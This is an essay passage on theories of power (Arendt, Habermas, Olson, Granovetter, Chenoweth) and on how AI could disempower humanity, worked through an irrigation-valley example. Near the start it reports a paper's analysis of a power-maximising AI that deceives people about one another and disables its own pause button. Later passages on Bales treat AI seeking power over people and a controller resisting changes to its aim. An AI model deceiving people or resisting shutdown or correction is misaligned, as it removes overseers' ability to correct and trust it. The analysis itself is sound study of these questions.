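Heitzig and Potham list ways in which an AI with this aim might behave badly, including deceiving people about one another. Their 2025 paper gives an example in which two people each decide whether to cooperate. If both do, each has a 3/4 chance of attaining their goal. If only one does, that person's chance is 1/3 and the other's is 1. If neither does, each has a 1/6 chance. When both know what the other will do, the stable result is that one cooperates and the other does not, for a total of −10 (with ζ = 2 and the other exponents at 1). But if the AI convinces each of them that the other will not cooperate, both will cooperate, since a 1/3 chance is better than 1/6, and the total rises to about −3.6.

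The AI would thus increase people's power to attain their goals by controlling what they believe, which is a form of power over them. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power. I find this unconvincing, because the score leaves out whatever is wrong with ruling people by deceiving them. As a remedy, they suggest penalising the AI for any gap between what people believe others will do and what the AI predicts.

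The AI might also resist being switched off. In the 2026 paper, it usually disables a button that would destroy it and leaves a pause button working. But if a person scores 100 with the AI's help and 90 without it, the AI leaves the pause button working only if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in eleven. If the person would score only 50 without the AI, the same equations lower that threshold to about one time in a hundred. So the more people depend on such an AI, the more likely it is to disable the pause button. One proposed countermeasure is to make the AI assume that it might break down or become corrupted, which would give it a reason to keep people from depending on it too much.

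Some of the other incentives are less alarming. The AI might end up with more power than the people it helps. Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot opening boxes of switches, where most of the switches have labels that only robots can read. It gives the human the switches the human can read and keeps the rest, because handing those over would waste time. The human gains power throughout, but the robot gains more. The AI might also be very protective. In one example, it gives someone a pill that would put them in a permanent coma only if the chance that they take it at any given step is below about one in a million.

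### What the number leaves out

The score depends heavily on how we list the goals. If the list counts ten varieties of melon as ten goals, a farmer who can grow nothing but melons scores higher than someone who can choose between farming, teaching and leaving the valley. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this kind of distortion and suggest making every possible state of the world a goal. But their 2025 paper had rejected a similar idea, partly because the results would change whenever someone described the world in finer detail.

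Luck can also count as power. The 2026 version allows goals to overlap, so "it rains" and "it rains or snows" could both be on the list. If it is certain to rain, both goals have a chance of 1 and the person gets one bit of power, although they have no control over the weather. Few people would say that this person has power over the rain, but counting luck need not always be a mistake. Abizadeh (2025) defends a kind of power in which outcomes come about without the person playing any causal role.

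The largest omission is how people can influence one another's goals and power, which Heitzig and Potham did not investigate. The measure captures some of this influence indirectly. If the warden might want to cut off Ben's water, Ben's chances are lower, and if "Ben's field is dry" is on the list of goals, the warden's score is higher. But being able to ruin Ben counts the same toward the warden's score as being able to grow another crop, so the score doesn't show that the warden has power over Ben. One of the axioms also requires that adding an all-powerful person leave the total unchanged, so a new dictator would affect the total only through the power everyone else lost.

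"Power with" is also mostly missing. If the AI predicts that the neighbours will keep digging out the canal, each household's score includes the water this brings, but no score reflects the households' ability to change the canal's course if they all agreed. Heitzig and Potham suggest in a footnote that one could also score groups by asking which shared goals they could attain together, but they have not built this into the measure.

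## What power do people have only by acting together?

The hundred households in the irrigated valley could change the canal's course only by acting together. The political theorist Hannah Arendt thought that only this kind of ability should be called power. Flynn's *Communicative Power in Habermas's Theory of Democracy* quotes her 1970 book *On Violence*, which defines power as the ability to act "in concert". It "belongs to a group" and lasts only as long as the group stays together. A president therefore has power only because many people let the president act for them, and loses it when they stop.

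Arendt (1969) had made most of the case for this view a year earlier, in *Reflections on Violence*. She complained that theorists on the left and the right treated violence as the extreme form of power. The sociologist C. Wright Mills called it "the ultimate kind of power", and Mao Zedong said that power grows out of the barrel of a gun. Arendt granted that they are right if power just means effective command, since most people obey someone holding a gun. But she pointed to another tradition, which she found in Athens, in Rome and among the revolutionaries of the eighteenth century. In that tradition, laws and governments rest on the support of citizens, and institutions "petrify and decay" when people stop upholding them.

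Power in this sense depends on how many people act together, while violence depends on weapons or other implements. A robber with a knife gets more reliable obedience from his victim than a government gets from its citizens, and one machine-gunner can hold off hundreds of well-organised people. But a large majority can silence a minority without using weapons. Arendt gives this last example herself, so she did not think power is always good for the people it affects.

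### When soldiers stop obeying

Arendt argued that a government's weapons help it only while soldiers and police are willing to use them. When they refuse, the weapons are useless to the government and may soon belong to the other side, as happened within hours in the Hungarian Revolution of 1956. She was answering theorists who said modern weapons made revolutions less and less likely. Revolutions have kept happening even though governments have always had far better weapons than rebels, so she thought further improvements hardly mattered. She concluded that obedience depends on opinion and on how many people share it, and that a revolution reveals, often very suddenly, that a government has lost its support.

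Her most recent example was France in May 1968. Students who meant only to challenge the universities set off a crisis in which the whole political system seemed to collapse. President Charles de Gaulle went to see General Massu and other army leaders by night and, in Arendt's telling, won their support with concessions. She thought he would not have had to leave Paris if commands had been enough. No revolution followed, because none of the students was prepared to take over the government.

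Arendt held that no government has ever relied on violence alone. Even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. Slave owners were outnumbered by their slaves, so they relied on solidarity with one another. She acknowledged that robot soldiers could change this.

The argument is hard to test. Arendt also writes that governments with no real support sometimes survive for a long time because nobody challenges them. A government that falls had therefore lost its power, but one that survives may have lost it too, so someone could fit almost any history to the theory afterwards. A real test needs a measure of support that does not depend on whether the government fell, such as how many people joined the protests or how many soldiers deserted.

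### Can violence create power?

Arendt thought that violence can destroy power but never create it. She was writing a few months after Soviet tanks had met unarmed resistance in Czechoslovakia, and she thought the victory of violence in such a clash was "hardly in doubt". Gandhi's campaign, in her view, would have ended in a massacre if he had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British. But she also argued that rulers who replace support with violence lose power themselves. Terror works best once a regime has isolated people so thoroughly that they cannot organise, but people that isolated cannot accomplish much for the regime either. Arendt thought Stalin's successors eased the terror because they saw that it would paralyse the country.

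"Never" seems too strong. Arendt discusses the anticolonial writer Frantz Fanon, who thought that fighting together binds people into a group. She agrees, but answers that the bond lasts only as long as the danger. That may often be true, but some guerrilla armies have become ruling parties and held together for decades, relying on loyalties their members formed during the war. Arendt could reply that the fighters' cooperation created this power and the shooting did not, but that would make her claim true mostly by definition.

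### Rule by Nobody

Arendt also described how people can lose power without anyone gaining it. She called bureaucracy "the rule by Nobody", because an intricate system of offices makes its decisions and no one is responsible for them. She argued that if tyranny is government that does not have to account for itself, bureaucracy is the most tyrannical kind, since there is nobody who could even be asked to answer for its decisions.

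Suppose the valley's warden retires and several offices take over. One measures the water, another works out each household's share by a formula, and a third opens and shuts the gates. When a household with a dry field complains to the gate office, it is sent to the formula office, where officials explain that they only apply rules written by a committee that no longer exists. Every official may be honest and kind. The households could have joined together to pressure the warden, but now they don't know whom to pressure. Arendt thought that people in this position find violence more tempting, and that this was why students in both the communist East and the capitalist West were rebelling against bureaucracies.

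Arendt probably exaggerated how complete rule by Nobody is, since most bureaucracies have ministers above them and courts that hear complaints. But the idea captures how the households have lost the power to act together even though no tyrant rules them. That loss is easy to miss when looking for a responsible agent, as Lukes does.

### What Habermas thought was missing

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas took a good deal from Arendt. According to the Hannah Arendt Center's *Habermas on Arendt's Conception of Power* (2013), he valued her attention to where power comes from rather than how people use it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objected that her definition leaves out strategic power, in which people impose their will on others. If two families compete for the post of warden, Arendt's account can explain why the post carries power, but it is much less useful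 for predicting which family will get it and what the winner will do to the other.

Kenney (1991), in *Habermas y el concepto de poder en la obra de Arendt*, defends Arendt by pointing out that she warned readers not to expect her distinctions to match watertight compartments in the real world, and that she discussed both power and violence when she wrote about actual wars. She also regarded competition as part of politics, as long as rivals treat one another as people and not as objects to manage. These points show that Arendt knew about strategic behaviour, but they don't amount to much of an account of it. Her concept therefore works better alongside Dahl's than in place of it.

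Habermas also doubted that lasting domination rests on freely formed opinions. He thought that institutions can quietly block the conversations in which people would discover their objections, and he called this structural violence. It is close to Lukes's third dimension of power and just as hard to detect. Kenney asks how anyone could tell a blocked conversation from an unblocked one. Kenney's own reply is better. He argues that rulers do not need majority support. If most people are passive, rulers only need more active support than any rival organisation has. His example is Augusto Pinochet, who ruled Chile brutally but still won more than two fifths of the vote in the 1988 plebiscite that he lost.

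In his later theory of democracy, Habermas separated the "communicative power" that citizens generate by discussing matters and reaching agreement from the "administrative power" of officials. Law is supposed to turn communicative power into administrative power, and officials act legitimately only if their power comes from citizens in this way. Flynn finds the idea of communicative power ambiguous, because Habermas sometimes seems to mean the influence of public discussion and sometimes a parliament's power to make binding decisions. The difference matters because citizens could discuss everything freely and still have no effect on what parliament does.

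### Is "power with" only a group's "power to"?

Arendt did not use the phrase "power with". According to EBSCO, Mary Follett, an early twentieth-century writer on management, contrasted "coactive" power, which people share, with "coercive" power over others. *The power of feminist theory* (Allen, 2025) draws on Arendt and others to treat domination, resistance and solidarity as interrelated forms of power. *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below* defines solidarity among otherwise powerless people as a collective ability to organise for social change.

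A choir's ability to sing in four parts seems to be ordinary "power to" held by a group. The scholar David Arndt reads Arendt in much this way, with power over others depending on a group's more basic power to act. Classifying group power as "power to" seems correct, since Lukes and others already count unions and clubs as agents. But it can mislead someone who wants to know how secure the power is, because a group, unlike a farmer planting melons alone, has to keep its members' cooperation, and any of them might withdraw it.

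It is also unclear whether a group keeps its power when it is not acting. In *The Human Condition* (1958), Arendt wrote that people's power "vanishes the moment they disperse". Taken literally, this implies that the valley's households lose their power every evening when they go home. Markell (2011), in *Power, Arrest, Dispersal*, observes that Arendt's line might depress people who had just watched the demonstrations in Cairo's Tahrir Square or the Occupy protests in New York.

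Arendt thought that what she called organisation preserves people's power while they are back in their private lives. The Hannah Arendt Center's *When Power is Lost* (2013) explains that laws, habits and institutions do this. According to Kenney, Arendt also thought that promises hold a group together if they are specific and limited and people keep renewing them. She contrasted these promises with the supposed contract in which everyone hands their power to a ruler. If the households have promised to meet at the canal each March, and usually do, it makes sense to say that even in January they have the power to clear it.

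### Why people who agree may not act

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a shared aim is often not enough to make people act together. Suppose a hundred households farm a valley, and digging out the canal takes each of them effort worth 10 sacks of grain. Each household's digging adds 50 sacks to the valley's harvest, spread evenly among all the households, so the one that digs gets back only half a sack. If everyone digs, each household gains 50 sacks and spends 10, which leaves it 40 sacks better off than if nobody had. But a household that stays at home while the other ninety-nine dig gains 49.5 sacks and spends nothing. Whatever the others do, each household does better by not digging. If they all reason like this, nobody digs and the canal fills with silt.

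Small groups have less trouble getting their members to contribute. If only four households shared the 50 sacks, each would get back 12.5 for its 10, and would dig even if nobody else did. Olson concluded that large groups usually need either compulsion or a benefit that only contributors receive. Some trade unions, for example, have made membership a condition of getting a job. The warden could likewise shut the gate on any household that does not dig. The households' power with one another would then depend partly on the warden's power over them.

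People cooperate more than this reasoning predicts. The economist John Ledyard's 1995 survey of laboratory games with the same structure found that people typically start by contributing about half of what they have, then give less in later rounds. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described farmers in Spain and the Philippines who had run shared irrigation systems for generations, largely by watching one another and fining those who broke the rules. So groups can solve free-riding without an outside enforcer, but it takes continued work, and a group that stops doing it may lose its collective power.

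People who would gladly join in if enough others did may never start. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must already be acting before that person will join. Granovetter imagined a hundred people in a square who might riot, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins. The person with threshold 2 then sees two rioters and joins, and so on until all hundred are rioting.

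If the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters first.

The two crowds are almost identical, with average thresholds of 49.5 and 49.51. Yet a newspaper would probably report a mob in the first case and one troublemaker among peaceful citizens in the second. Granovetter found a similar jump when thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25, so the result does not depend on such a neat sequence of thresholds. With a standard deviation of 12, about 4% of people riot, and with a standard deviation of 13, almost everyone does.

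This is a problem for Arendt's claim that obedience depends on how many people share an opinion. The people in both crowds may be equally angry, but only one crowd can act on that anger. Granovetter's basic model simplifies by assuming that everyone can see everyone else and nobody leaves. He also considered crowds in which people pay more attention to friends than to strangers, where the outcome depends on who knows whom as well as on the thresholds.

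The economist Timur Kuran added that people often conceal what they want, which he called preference falsification. Someone who hates the government but fears trouble will praise it in public, which helps convince others who hate it that they are alone. James C. Scott's "hidden transcript" describes the same concealment, but Kuran was interested in how it can suddenly end. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he applied the idea to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. Once a few people protest openly, protesting becomes safer for the next few, and opposition can grow very fast even if hardly anyone has changed their mind. Nobody can predict this well because nobody knows how many people must protest before others will join them. A few months after the Berlin Wall fell, a survey institute asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. Kuran reports that 76%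 said it had taken them completely by surprise, and only 5% said they had expected it.

Kuran's theory explains how the untested governments in Arendt's essay can last so long. It also suggests that people can have power as a group without knowing it. They might have been able to bring down their government years earlier if they had known how many others wanted to.

Political organisers try to overcome these obstacles before a crisis. In *AI and Practicing Democracy*, Lin and Ganz describe organising as turning the resources people already have into the power they need, by building relationships, planning together and training new leaders. In Granovetter's terms, someone who has promised friends they will come needs to see fewer strangers there first. Lin and Ganz also value union campaigns, such as the Writers Guild of America's contract negotiations, for giving members practice in using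 collective power. Their evidence is mainly their own experience of teaching and organising, so it does not show how much difference such practice makes.

### Do numbers beat weapons?

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared mainly violent campaigns with mainly nonviolent ones. They studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to bring down a government, drive out an occupier or secede, leaving out very small ones. They counted a campaign as a success only if it achieved its full aim within about a year of its peak and clearly contributed to the outcome. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

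Chenoweth and Stephan's explanation is close to Arendt's. Most people can join a boycott or a strike, but few are able and willing to fight, so the average nonviolent campaign had around 200,000 participants, against about 50,000 for the average violent one. Soldiers are also more likely to have relatives and neighbours in a large, varied crowd, and may then refuse to shoot. Such defections made campaigns considerably more likely to succeed. In Bangladesh in August 2024, for example, the army's commanders decided that their soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew, Reuters reported, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled the next day.

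In the original data, no campaign failed if at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. Chenoweth later identified two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain from 2011. Bahrain's monarchy had recruited many of its security forces abroad, and Saudi troops came to support it. Both groups had fewer ties to the protesters than local conscripts would have had. The case supports Arendt's point that everything depends on whether soldiers obey, but it shows that even a huge crowd may not be able to influence them.

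The comparison is an imperfect test of whether large numbers of people are more effective than weapons. Groups often take up arms because peaceful protest looks hopeless, so violent campaigns may have faced harsher governments from the start. Nonviolent campaigns still did better when Chenoweth and Stephan took account of how democratic and how strong each state was, but these measures cannot capture everything that makes a government hard to remove. The data also leave out movements that the police crushed before they could grow. "Mainly nonviolent" campaigns can include a good deal of rioting, as the sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley showed in 2018. Three quarters of the armed campaigns failed, which is evidence against the idea that power comes mainly from weapons. The data are weaker evidence that a particular armed movement would have done better without its guns.

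Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth extended the list to 2019 and found that their success rate fell from 65% in the 1990s to below 34% after 2010. Chenoweth attributes this partly to governments, which have learned from one another how to watch, divide and discredit movements, but more to changes in the movements. Average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Movements came to rely more on street demonstrations than on strikes, although strikes put more pressure on a government. Social media helped them gather crowds quickly, often before they had built an organisation that could plan the next step or hold people together under repression. More of them also had violent fringes, which tend to put off supporters and give soldiers a reason to shoot.

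Arendt would have expected these smaller crowds and weaker organisations to cause such a decline. But violent campaigns also did worse, with only 8% succeeding after 2010, and a shortage of strikes can hardly explain that. Governments may have become better at defeating every kind of challenge. Or the governments that were easiest to topple may already have fallen by 2010, leaving later movements to face the tougher ones.

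## What would it mean for a whole society to lose power?

When a protest movement fails, its members don't get what they wanted, but their government usually does. It is less clear what it would mean for a whole society, or for humanity, to lose power, because there may be no human winner.

Bales distinguishes three ways in which AI systems could disempower people. *Domination* corresponds to "power over", and *incapacitation*, the loss of the capacity to build a good life, corresponds to "power to". *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of "whatever influence we would otherwise have" over the decisions that shape civilisation.

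Disenfranchisement does not match any of the senses of power exactly. In a note, Bales relates it to the loss of "power with", but adds that one could also describe it as society losing "power over" and "power to". The match with "power with" is rather loose, because people might go on running choirs, clubs and even towns together while AI systems decided everything of wider importance. Conversely, a human tyrant who stopped everyone else from organising would not disenfranchise humanity in Bales's sense, since a human would still be directing society. The term therefore applies to humans as a species, and most people could lose their say long before humanity was disenfranchised.

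These losses can happen separately. People could be rich and free from orders but have no say in where civilisation is going. Extinction would plausibly involve disenfranchisement too, though Bales notes an odd exception, in which people leave behind a plan that AI systems carry out after they are gone. He also thinks disenfranchisement would make extinction more likely, because people who care whether humanity survives now make many of the important decisions, and that safeguard would disappear.

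### Why AI could gain power without humans losing it

A simple argument for expecting human disempowerment goes like this:

1. Whenever someone gains power, someone else loses it.
2. AI systems will gain power.
3. Therefore others, probably including humans, will lose it.

Bales argued in an April 2024 working paper that this is an equivocation, because "power" means different things in the two premises. The first premise is true of domination, since nobody can dominate without someone to dominate. But it is false of "power to". A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do much more, while the patients also become able to do more.

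The second premise is mainly about "power to". The usual reason for believing it is the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that AI systems with many different goals would have reason to acquire the same things, such as money and technology, because these help with almost any goal. This thesis is about what AI systems could achieve rather than whom they would control.

Bales deliberately avoids the stronger claim that power is zero-sum. Showing that gains and losses cancel out would require measuring both on a common scale, and what a dominated person loses may not be the same thing the dominator gains.

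The equivocation matters in practice because most news about AI progress concerns "power to", the ability to get things done. We can learn that a new model designs better pumps and still know very little about whether anyone will have less say as a result. People might have less say if, for instance, the pump's owner drained everyone else's well, but that would need a further argument.

### When would humans lose power after all?

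Bales considers two better arguments. In one, AI systems seek power over people, perhaps to obtain human labour or to prevent people from switching them off or building a rival system.

This argument works best if AI systems are neither too weak nor too strong. Weak systems could not control people. Very strong systems might not try to, because they could do the work better themselves and human anger would pose little threat to them. Bales calls the range in between the "Goldilocks zone". If AI abilities grow fairly continuously, AI systems should pass through this zone. But it may not exist, because any system strong enough to control people might already have no use for them. People might also lose power only until the systems outgrew the zone and stopped controlling them.

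On the other hand, a system could be strong in the ways that matter for seizing power and weak in others. For example, it might be excellent at finance and hacking but still need people to repair power lines. AI abilities have been quite uneven so far, so this possibility deserves more weight than it would if we assumed a single general level of ability.

Even an AI system in the Goldilocks zone might find it better to pay people than to force them. War harms the winner too, and people would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled, perhaps in alliance with others. Bales cites a 2008 study by Martin and colleagues, which found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that trade with many countries can make war more likely because each country depends less on any one partner. This suggests that trade would keep the peace best if there were only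 one advanced AI system. Peaceful trade would complicate the argument that AI would dominate people, but it would not rule out domination, since an employer can also have a good deal of power over its workers.

How much people would lose also depends on what the AI systems are trying to do. Bales gives the example of a stock-trading system. Its goal might be to advise, within the next minute, on whether to make a particular trade, or it might be to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. The second goal is *broadly scoped*, meaning it covers long periods and large scales. A system with such a goal could always use more labour and resources, and might treat even slight human interference as a threat. A system with the narrow goal would have little reason to run people's lives, let alone civilisation.

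Even AI systems with modest goals could cause people to lose power. Many systems that each took a little could together leave people with nothing. And if seizing control were easy enough, a coalition of AI systems might do it because that was the most convenient way for each to achieve its small aim.

Bales's other argument starts from "power to" and does not depend on the Goldilocks zone. AI systems could gain land, energy and factories without giving anyone an order, and still leave people with too little to live well. Whether this happens depends partly on how they gain resources, since a new mining technique may increase the supply for everyone, while a company that takes over existing mines leaves less for others. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined the extreme case, in which an AI with no feelings about people uses the atoms in their bodies for something else. Bales calls this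 a chilling thought but points out that it depends on disputable assumptions, including that the AI has an extraordinarily broad goal.

Bales also describes a much gentler case, in which humans keep most of the Earth and flourish there while AI systems settle the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. The AI systems might spare the Earth because they care about people a little, or because people have weapons that would make an attack too risky. Humans would have no say over almost all of civilisation. Bales counts this as disenfranchisement but leaves open whether it is "disempowerment". One reason for doubt is that his definition compares people's influence with what they would otherwise have had. If humans would never have left the solar system without AI, it is hard to see what influence over the galaxy they have lost.

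Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if AI systems become far more capable than people, have broadly scoped goals that humans failed to control, and seek power without limit. But he regards the existing arguments for these assumptions as speculative, and he guesses that AI will not seek power without limit. That guess is reassuring only about AI takeover, his main subject, and not about human rulers who use obedient AI systems or losses of power that nobody intended.

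### Who would have the power afterwards?

*Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of informal notes posted online, sorts the possibilities by whether humans or AI systems end up with concentrated power, and by whether someone sought this or it emerged without a plan. The notes treat both distinctions as matters of degree. They also distinguish power concentration, where a few actors hold most of the power, from a "power shift", where many actors still hold power but none is human. So AI systems could take over without any one system being in charge.

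Society could also end up with nobody able to direct it. In an arms race, for example, every government may want to stop, but none can safely stop alone.

| Outcome | Who can still steer? | Example | Is humanity disenfranchised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few humans gain what the rest lose | Those few | A junta runs the army and the economy with obedient AI systems | No, but nearly everyone has lost their say |
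| AI systems gain it | The AI systems | AI systems run the economy for aims of their own and nobody can overrule them | Yes |
| Nobody gains it | Nobody | Rival firms and states hand decisions to AI because the others do | Yes, unless people can still agree to stop |

Real cases may fall between these rows or move from one to another. A junta that always followed its AI systems' advice but no longer understood it would have moved much of the way from the first row to the second. Gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people step by step without any seizure of power, could end in any of the three rows.

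The last outcome is the hardest to recognise, partly because scholars have few shared terms for it. Hayward and Lukes observe that the debate about powerful agents and the debate inspired by Foucault have rarely engaged with each other. Observers can also conclude too soon that nobody is responsible. Dowding argues that groups often fail to secure their interests because of their own size, resources and circumstances, without anyone trying to stop them. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, reply that powerful people may have created those circumstances, whether or not they meant to. In the United States, for instance, workers find it hard to form unions partly because they have weak legal protection against being fired for organising, and employers who break the law face mild penalties. A claim that a society has simply lost the ability to steer therefore requires checking who wrote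 the rules and who gains from keeping them.

### The canal after automation

Suppose the hundred households in the irrigated valley still dig out their canal each March. As before, each household's digging takes effort worth 10 sacks and adds half a sack to every household's harvest, so when all of them dig, each ends up 40 sacks better off.

Thirty of the households live at the bottom of the canal and get their water last. The warden and the seventy households above them could easily leave them short in July. But if the bottom thirty then stayed home from the digging the following March, every household's harvest would fall by 15 sacks. The strikers would be only 5 sacks each worse off, because they would be spared the digging. So the others have a good reason to let the water through.

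Now the valley buys a dredging machine, and an AI controller set to maximize the total harvest takes over the gates. Nobody has to dig, and better timing adds another 5 sacks per household. Each household is 55 sacks ahead instead of 40, and all hundred are delighted.

A few years later, the controller calculates that the total would be higher still if more of the water stayed in the upper fields. The top seventy households now come out 65 sacks ahead and the bottom thirty come out 40 ahead, which raises the average to 57.5. The bottom households are no worse off than when they dug, but their complaints have no effect because they no longer do any work they could refuse to do. The top households have less reason to notice, but they could not strike either if the controller later found a better use for their water.

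Something similar may happen on real canals. *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons* (Ostrom and Gardner, 1993) studies how farmers near the water source and farmers far from it decide whether to help maintain an irrigation system, and how bargaining can benefit both. *Factors Affecting Collective Actions in Farmer-Managed Irrigation Systems of Nepal* (2018) examines data on 232 farmer-run systems. Many divert the river with boulders and wood. Floods wash these away, and rebuilding takes so much labour that the upstream farmers need help from those downstream. Permanent concrete structures need much less labour, and the study argues that this weakens the downstream farmers' bargaining position.

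In the study, permanent structures were associated with lower trust among the farmers, but with no significant difference in how well they maintained the system. This evidence is modest because the data cannot show that the concrete caused the distrust, and bargaining power was not among the variables. The study's variable list also codes high trust as the lowest number, which leaves some doubt about the direction of the result. Lined canals, which leak less and bring more water to the bottom of the system, were associated with better maintenance and more trust, so better engineering does not always divide farmers. The effect may depend on whether an improvement gets water to the farmers at the bottom or only makes their help unnecessary.

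The valley's households could give up the digging and all the other daily work on the canal and still control it by meeting each March to decide what the controller should aim for. Tang and Ostrom, in *The Governance and Management of Irrigation Systems*, distinguish managing a system day to day from governing it, which includes making the rules about who gets water, who works and what happens to people who cheat.

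People can also lose the power to govern a shared resource while still doing the work of maintaining it. Tang and Ostrom describe Tanrwan, a village in the Indian state of Bihar where farmers already repaired their channels twice a year and sent patrols upstream to stop others from taking the water. In 1978 a government agency set up an official farmers' society there. It required the farmers to line 3.1 kilometres of channel with bricks and to share water by a rotation that did not suit their land. The farmers wanted to let the earth settle before lining the channels, but the agency interpreted the delay as a lack of cooperation. The farmers ended up cooperating less than they had before the agency intervened.

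The March meeting is very valuable to the valley, but only if its decisions take effect. Before automation, the households could back up a decision by refusing to dig. Afterwards, they depend on whoever can change the controller's instructions. If that is the warden, a human has gained the power the households lost. If the controller resists changes to its aim, an AI system has gained that power. And if the gates, the dredger and the weather forecasts come from different suppliers, whose systems all depend on one another, perhaps nobody can change the schedule without breaking something.

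### Would the outcome change if people wanted something else?

Good harvests do not show whether the households have influence, since the harvests might have been the same whatever the households wanted. The political theorist Brian Barry, whom Lukes and Haglund discuss, defined power as the ability to change outcomes in the direction one wants. Getting what one wants without trying is luck. If Mexico's interests happen to be closer to those of the United States than Costa Rica's are, Mexico will get what it wants more often, but that makes it luckier, not more powerful.

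This suggests testing influence by asking whether the outcome would change if people wanted something else. Suppose most households decided they would rather grow fruit trees, which need water at different times and would lower the harvest as the controller measures it. In the old valley, they could have agreed on a new schedule in March and expected the warden to follow it, but in the new one the controller would go on maximising sacks of grain. The households seemed to be in charge while they wanted grain, but they were only lucky that the controller's goal matched their own.

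A test of whether a society has power should consider what would happen if a large number of people changed their minds, since one household's change of mind should not redirect the whole canal. The change must also come from something other than the controller, such as a traveller who introduces people to peaches. If the controller also ran the valley's news service and taught everyone to love grain, wishes and outcomes would always match, but only because the controller had adjusted the wishes.

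A system built to carry out people's wishes would pass the test for disenfranchisement, because households that asked for fruit trees would get the water for them. But the test can miss domination as Pettit defines it. The households might still be dominated if the controller or its owner could stop acting on their requests at any time.

Dowding took the idea of luck further by calling some groups *systematically lucky*, meaning that the way society is organised gives them what they want without their having to act. His example was capitalists. Elected politicians look after capitalists' interests because politicians need a healthy economy to win the next election. To tell luck from power, he suggested looking at what happens when someone challenges the group's interests, because only a powerful group can respond.

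Lukes and Haglund object that capitalists have power even when they make no special effort, because their normal business constrains politicians. They also argue that the Scandinavian countries' different income distribution and welfare provision show that political choices affect how much power capitalists have. The objection seems right about capitalists. If they came to want something else, they would invest differently and politicians would notice. The households after automation have nothing comparable to withdraw, so "lucky" describes them better. But Lukes and Haglund also worry that talk of luck makes political choices look like fate, and this applies to the valley too. Somebody chose to have the controller maximise the total harvest, and could have chosen an aim that protected the bottom fields.

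### Could they get it back?

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count human disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and have no realistic way to restore it. People can hand decisions to AI without meeting this definition, even if they don't supervise every action or understand every component, as long as they can still change what the systems aim for, challenge their decisions and revise the arrangement. A society could be permanently disempowered and still prosper.

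To take back control of the water, the valley's households need some way to override the controller, enough agreement to use it, people who know how to run the canal, and enough stored grain to survive some mistakes. If they have only lost their shovels, they can buy new ones in a week. If the valley's population has doubled because of the bigger harvests, switching the controller off might cause a famine, even if the households have the legal right to do it. But they might still be able to give the controller a different aim while it keeps running, so losing one way to regain control does not prove that they have lost all the others.

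Nobody can directly observe that a loss of power is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that neither a failure to recover by some date nor a low estimated chance of recovery proves that recovery is impossible. Anyone who claims that a distribution of power is entrenched, meaning that people can no longer contest or reverse it, must therefore explain why each realistic way of recovering power would fail.

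The revolution of 1989 took most East Germans by surprise, which is some reason to be cautious about such claims. But it depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, so it is weaker evidence about a society in which machines have replaced them. The households could learn more by turning the controller off for a week each spring, while a failure would still do little harm.

### Did humanity ever steer its own history?

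One might object that humanity has no influence to lose. Nobody decided that humanity should take up farming, move into cities or industrialize. Most of history looks like the unplanned result of many people pursuing their own ends, and often hardly any of them wanted that result.

This is largely true, but influence does not require a plan. In most countries, no one planned the long fall in birth rates. It happened in large part because couples came to want fewer children and could act on that wish. If they had still wanted six children, the world would look quite different today, so the outcome meets the test of influence.

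Humanity has also sometimes changed course on purpose, though that doesn't show it is in control of its history. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they largely did so. An international vaccination campaign eradicated smallpox by 1980.

Bales's definition fits this patchy record because it concerns whatever influence humans would otherwise have, which may be small. But any claim of disenfranchisement then depends on a guess about what would have happened without AI. If states would have stayed trapped in arms races anyway, AI might take little influence from them in that respect. It might even give them more, for example by helping them check whether their rivals were keeping an agreement.

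The objection has more force against claims about ordinary people. A medieval serf had almost no say over the course of civilisation, and many people alive now have little more. If AI systems took over decisions that a few governments and companies make today, many people's influence might hardly change. But they would lose the chance to gain a say later, a chance that the descendants of many serfs did have and used.

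### Can a society lose something that nobody possesses?

Iris Marion Young saw power as a relation, not something people own, so she would have objected to the idea of power passing from humans to AI systems. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), she discussed a judge, who has power over a prisoner only because guards, clerks, wardens and parole officers carry out the judge's decisions. The judge doesn't own this power, and someone who looks only at the judge and the prisoner will miss most of what keeps the prisoner in the cell.

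The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related, "systemic" conception, on which social systems give different people different abilities to act. It also reports the philosopher Martin Saar's argument that this is a more complex version of the view that agents have power over one another, not a rival to it. That seems a sensible way to combine the two, since a judge can send people to prison, but explaining why requires describing the court.

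Young's criticism does apply to some common claims about AI. Without a shared scale for measuring power, it means little to say that AI systems will have 90% of the power or that humanity has lost half of its share. The tests of influence and permanence still work, because they only require comparing what would happen if people wanted one thing with what would happen if they wanted another.

Her view also makes it easier to see how power can disappear without anyone gaining it. The bottom households' influence consisted in the others' need for their help every March. The dredger ended that need, and nobody else acquired the influence that went with it. If power were a kind of stuff, whatever the valley's households lost would have to be somewhere, and it would make sense to look for whoever took it.

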